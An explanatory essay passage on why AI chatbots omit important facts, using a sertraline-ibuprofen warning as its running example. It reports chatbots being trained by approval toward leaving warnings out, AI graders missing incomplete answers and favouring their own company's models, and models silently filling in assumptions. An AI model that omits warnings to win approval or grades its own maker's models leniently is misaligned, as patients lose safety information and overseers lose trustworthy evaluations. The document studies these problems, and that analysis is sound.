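Teaching people to check other sources probably works better when the instruction is specific. In Bahner's experiment, students who spotted the wrong diagnosis had checked an average of 89% of the relevant readings for earlier diagnoses, while those who followed it had checked 49%. The careful students may already have been more able, so this doesn't prove that their habit of checking made the difference. But students could do a full check only because they had learned which readings mattered for each fault.

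A patient needs similar guidance. The woman taking ibuprofen could check other sources and still miss the warning. An instruction such as "Read the interactions section of the official leaflet for any new medicine" would lead her to it, even if she had no reason to suspect an interaction.

People could also schedule regular practice without AI to keep their skills in use, but this may not be enough. The doctors in the Polish colonoscopy study already had regular days without the software, and their detection rate still fell. Doctors rarely learn about growths they have missed, so they can do many unaided procedures without getting feedback on their mistakes.

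Practice with feedback is easier to arrange for written work. For one prescription in 20, a pharmacist could write down what the patient needs to know, then open the AI's draft and compare the two. Anything important that appears only in the AI's draft is something the pharmacist forgot. A pharmacist who handles 100 prescriptions a day would do this five times, which adds up to 15 minutes if each comparison takes three minutes.

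### How approval can reward an omission

Developers train chatbots partly on human approval. People compare pairs of answers and choose the better one, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. The developers then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. A common version assumes that the scores r of two answers determine how often people prefer one to the other:

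P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Suppose two replies about sertraline are the same except that reply A warns about ibuprofen and reply B doesn't, which makes B a little shorter. One rater in five realizes that the warning matters and chooses A. The others have a mild preference for short replies and choose B 65% of the time. The share of raters who choose A is

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.35 = 0.48

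or 48%. The reward model will therefore learn to score A about 0.08 lower than B, and training will push the chatbot slightly toward leaving the warning out. With these preferences, more than 23% of raters would have to recognize the warning's importance for training to favor it.

If the other raters preferred longer replies instead, training would favor the warning, but also padding. If both replies left the warning out, the raters' choice between them couldn't teach the chatbot to include it.

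Raters probably overlook many omissions, as the readers of one-sided arguments about a school merger did, so they can easily approve of an answer without knowing what it lacks.

AI graders, which can stand in for human raters, have the same weakness. DeLucia and colleagues tested how well AI judges ranked incomplete medical answers below complete ones. The judges scored between 0.49 and 0.66, where 0.5 is chance, excluding one test whose design inflated the results. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers using the judges' scores, clinicians would have had to review at least 90% of all answers. These results cover graders, so they don't show how much a chatbot trained on such grades would learn to leave out.

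### Rewarding what experts expect

Developers can reward an answer for including specific items that experts have listed, rather than for winning general approval. HealthBench, a test from OpenAI, has 5,000 health conversations with criteria written by clinicians. When DeLucia and colleagues gave AI judges these criteria for one set of answers, the judges scored 0.85 to 0.93 at telling complete answers from incomplete ones. For a different set of answers, with criteria written by an AI model, the judges scored 0.50 or 0.51, no better than guessing.

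The contrast exaggerates the value of the clinicians' criteria. The test's results were inflated because another AI model had used the same criteria to decide which answers counted as complete. The two sets of answers also came from different sources. Still, clinicians' criteria have an obvious advantage, because a list can expose only the gaps its author thought of.

Expert criteria can also make answers longer. If a model gains a point for each listed item and never loses any, adding another sentence can't lower its score. HealthBench also includes criteria that subtract points, but DeLucia and colleagues left these out of their analysis. AI judges without expert criteria are likely to make the problem worse. When they wrongly called an answer incomplete, 50% to 81% of the errors came from flagging something that wasn't essential. A chatbot trained to score well with these judges would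 learn to include such details.

A strict word limit might lead a model to drop an important fact that isn't on the list to make room for a minor one that is. Developers could check for this by having experts write two lists for some questions and using only one of them in training. If answers then cover more of the training list but no more of the other, the model has learned to include the listed facts rather than what patients need.

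### Asking for missing facts and stating assumptions

Chatbots also leave things out because users don't mention a relevant fact. If the woman with the bad knee hadn't mentioned ibuprofen, the chatbot could have asked what else she takes, listed the common interactions, or stated that it was assuming she takes nothing else. Any of these would have given her a chance to see that ibuprofen might matter.

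*AGENTHABIT* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared how 18 models handle 86 everyday tasks. When information was missing, most GPT and Claude models tended to state their assumptions, while Qwen's and Google's models often filled it in without asking the user or saying what they had assumed. One of the paper's examples is a travel plan that assumes access to a car. Someone who relies on public transport might notice this only after booking a room.

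These habits are hard to change. Prompts easily shifted some of the 23 behaviors in the study but had almost no effect on others. A model trained on examples of another model's work kept much of its original behavior. Testing a model is more reliable than asking it how it usually behaves, because the models' descriptions matched their most common behavior on only about half of the measures. In the study, one AI model played the users and another labeled the behavior. The labels matched the human annotators' majority choice about 84% of the time.

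Stating an assumption helps only if the model recognizes that something is missing. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) tested whether models do this by deleting the second half of the user's last message in 50 HealthBench conversations. Four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, replied to the shortened conversations. A good reply would acknowledge the missing information, express suitable uncertainty or ask a question. The table shows how different graders judged a sample of 50 replies.

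| Grader | Replies judged appropriate |
|---|---|
| Four AI judges | 66% to 84% |
| More lenient clinician | 70% |
| Stricter clinician | 52% |
| Majority of the two clinicians and Afrasyab, who is also a physician | 54% |

Nearly half of the replies were too confident by the stricter clinician's standard. The AI judges were more lenient and tended to favor models from their own company, enough to change which model appeared least overconfident. A company that uses its own model as a grader during training could therefore reinforce the overconfidence it wants to remove.

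The deletions only roughly imitated what patients leave out. Afrasyab judged that only 19 of the 33 different conversations in the sample lacked information needed for an answer. In 24 of the 33, the message stopped in the middle of a word, a clue that a forgetful patient wouldn't give. Of the 28 replies to clinical questions with a real gap, the stricter clinician approved 46%, while the AI judges approved 79% on average.

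A model that always asked for more information would also have scored perfectly on this test. A fairer version would include complete questions and count unnecessary requests as false alarms. Developers need the same balance in training, because a chatbot rewarded for every question it asks will start asking people for details it doesn't need.

### Training for what users can do later

Liu and colleagues argue that developers should train AI to build people's long-term competence, as a good mentor does by knowing when not to help. They don't think surface-level changes will achieve this. Their evidence for such training is indirect, because they did not train a model this way.

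Bastani's randomized trial is better evidence that this could work, because its guided tutor avoided most of the harm that an ordinary chatbot caused.

Training a chatbot to make people more competent requires measuring what they can do without it. Raters can approve an answer within seconds, but developers would have to wait weeks for this measurement. They would also have to decide which ability to test, because a chatbot that makes people better at fractions hasn't necessarily made them better at noticing what an explanation leaves out.

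Hints are also the wrong choice when someone needs a warning. A chatbot shouldn't make the woman taking ibuprofen guess why combining it with sertraline might be dangerous. But it could teach her something while warning her: "Always check a new medicine against the ones you already take. Taking sertraline with ibuprofen raises the risk of stomach bleeding." The first sentence gives her a check she can use for any future prescription.

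Researchers could test whether that sentence makes a lasting difference by randomly assigning people to get answers about medicines with or without it. A month later, they could show everyone an answer about an unfamiliar medicine that doesn't mention interactions. If the people who had seen the sentence are more likely to ask about interactions, the chatbot has improved their ability to notice at least that omission.

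### What developers require of their models

OpenAI's public Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* quotes a rule from an earlier version that forbids lying "by omitting important context". In the *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI also committed to the principle that people should have easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information, which would seem to include a warning about internal bleeding.

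OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026, announced a version of the Model Spec organized around five values, including honesty and human agency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about, and supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

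This description of honesty clearly covers a chatbot that considers the interaction with ibuprofen and hides it. It fits less well when the chatbot never considers the interaction, because everything in the reply can then be truthful while the patient is in the same danger. Care, another of the five values, is more relevant to that case because it includes doing work that people can rely on.

*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage in which OpenAI criticizes models that optimize for "immediate approval". OpenAI wants a model to consider how a user might respond to "overlooked consequences", but not to replace the user's judgment with its own. For the accountant with two job offers, this would mean mentioning the retirement contributions she didn't ask about and leaving the decision to her. Mowshowitz complains that many of the document's new examples have obvious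 answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Deciding how many overlooked consequences to mention is one such case.

The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude counts creating false impressions through selective framing as deception. Claude is also expected to share relevant information by default, unless other considerations outweigh doing so. This second expectation comes closer to requiring complete answers, but it still depends on the model recognizing what is relevant.

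These documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, which may differ from what the models do. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), OpenAI has acknowledged that its current models don't yet fully follow the updated Model Spec and is exploring new training methods.

A follow-up question could show which kind of training a model needs. If a chatbot's reply leaves out the interaction between sertraline and ibuprofen, a tester can ask in a new conversation whether the two are safe together. If the chatbot then gives the right warning, it had the information but left it out, and rewarding more complete answers may help. If it gets the answer wrong, it needs better information.

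### Complete answers that people will read

Rewarding complete answers can defeat its purpose if people read long answers less carefully. The invented numbers below show how often a patient would see the warning about ibuprofen in three kinds of reply.

| Reply | Includes the warning | Patient reads as far as the warning | Patient sees the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 words | 80% | 95% | 76% |
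| 900 words, warning near the end | 98% | 60% | 59% |
| 900 words, warning at the start | 98% | 95% | 93% |

The long format that puts the warning near the end omits it much less often than the short format, but fewer patients see it. Training that rewards only the presence of the warning would score the two long formats equally. Developers could instead give test readers a realistic amount of time with each reply, then ask them whether it is safe to keep taking ibuprofen. Training on the results would reward a chatbot for putting the most important facts first and cutting anything that distracts from them.

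This method still relies on someone knowing which question to ask, so experts would have to choose the facts that matter. It also takes more work than asking people which reply they prefer, so developers might reserve it for subjects where a missed fact can do serious harm.

A short reply can also name subjects it doesn't cover. "I haven't covered alcohol or pregnancy" takes six words, while explaining both might take 200. A pregnant patient then knows what to ask next. But a long list of exclusions would be as easy to skip as a long answer, and a patient may not realize that an excluded subject applies to her. The woman has already said she takes ibuprofen every day, so the reply itself should include the bleeding risk.
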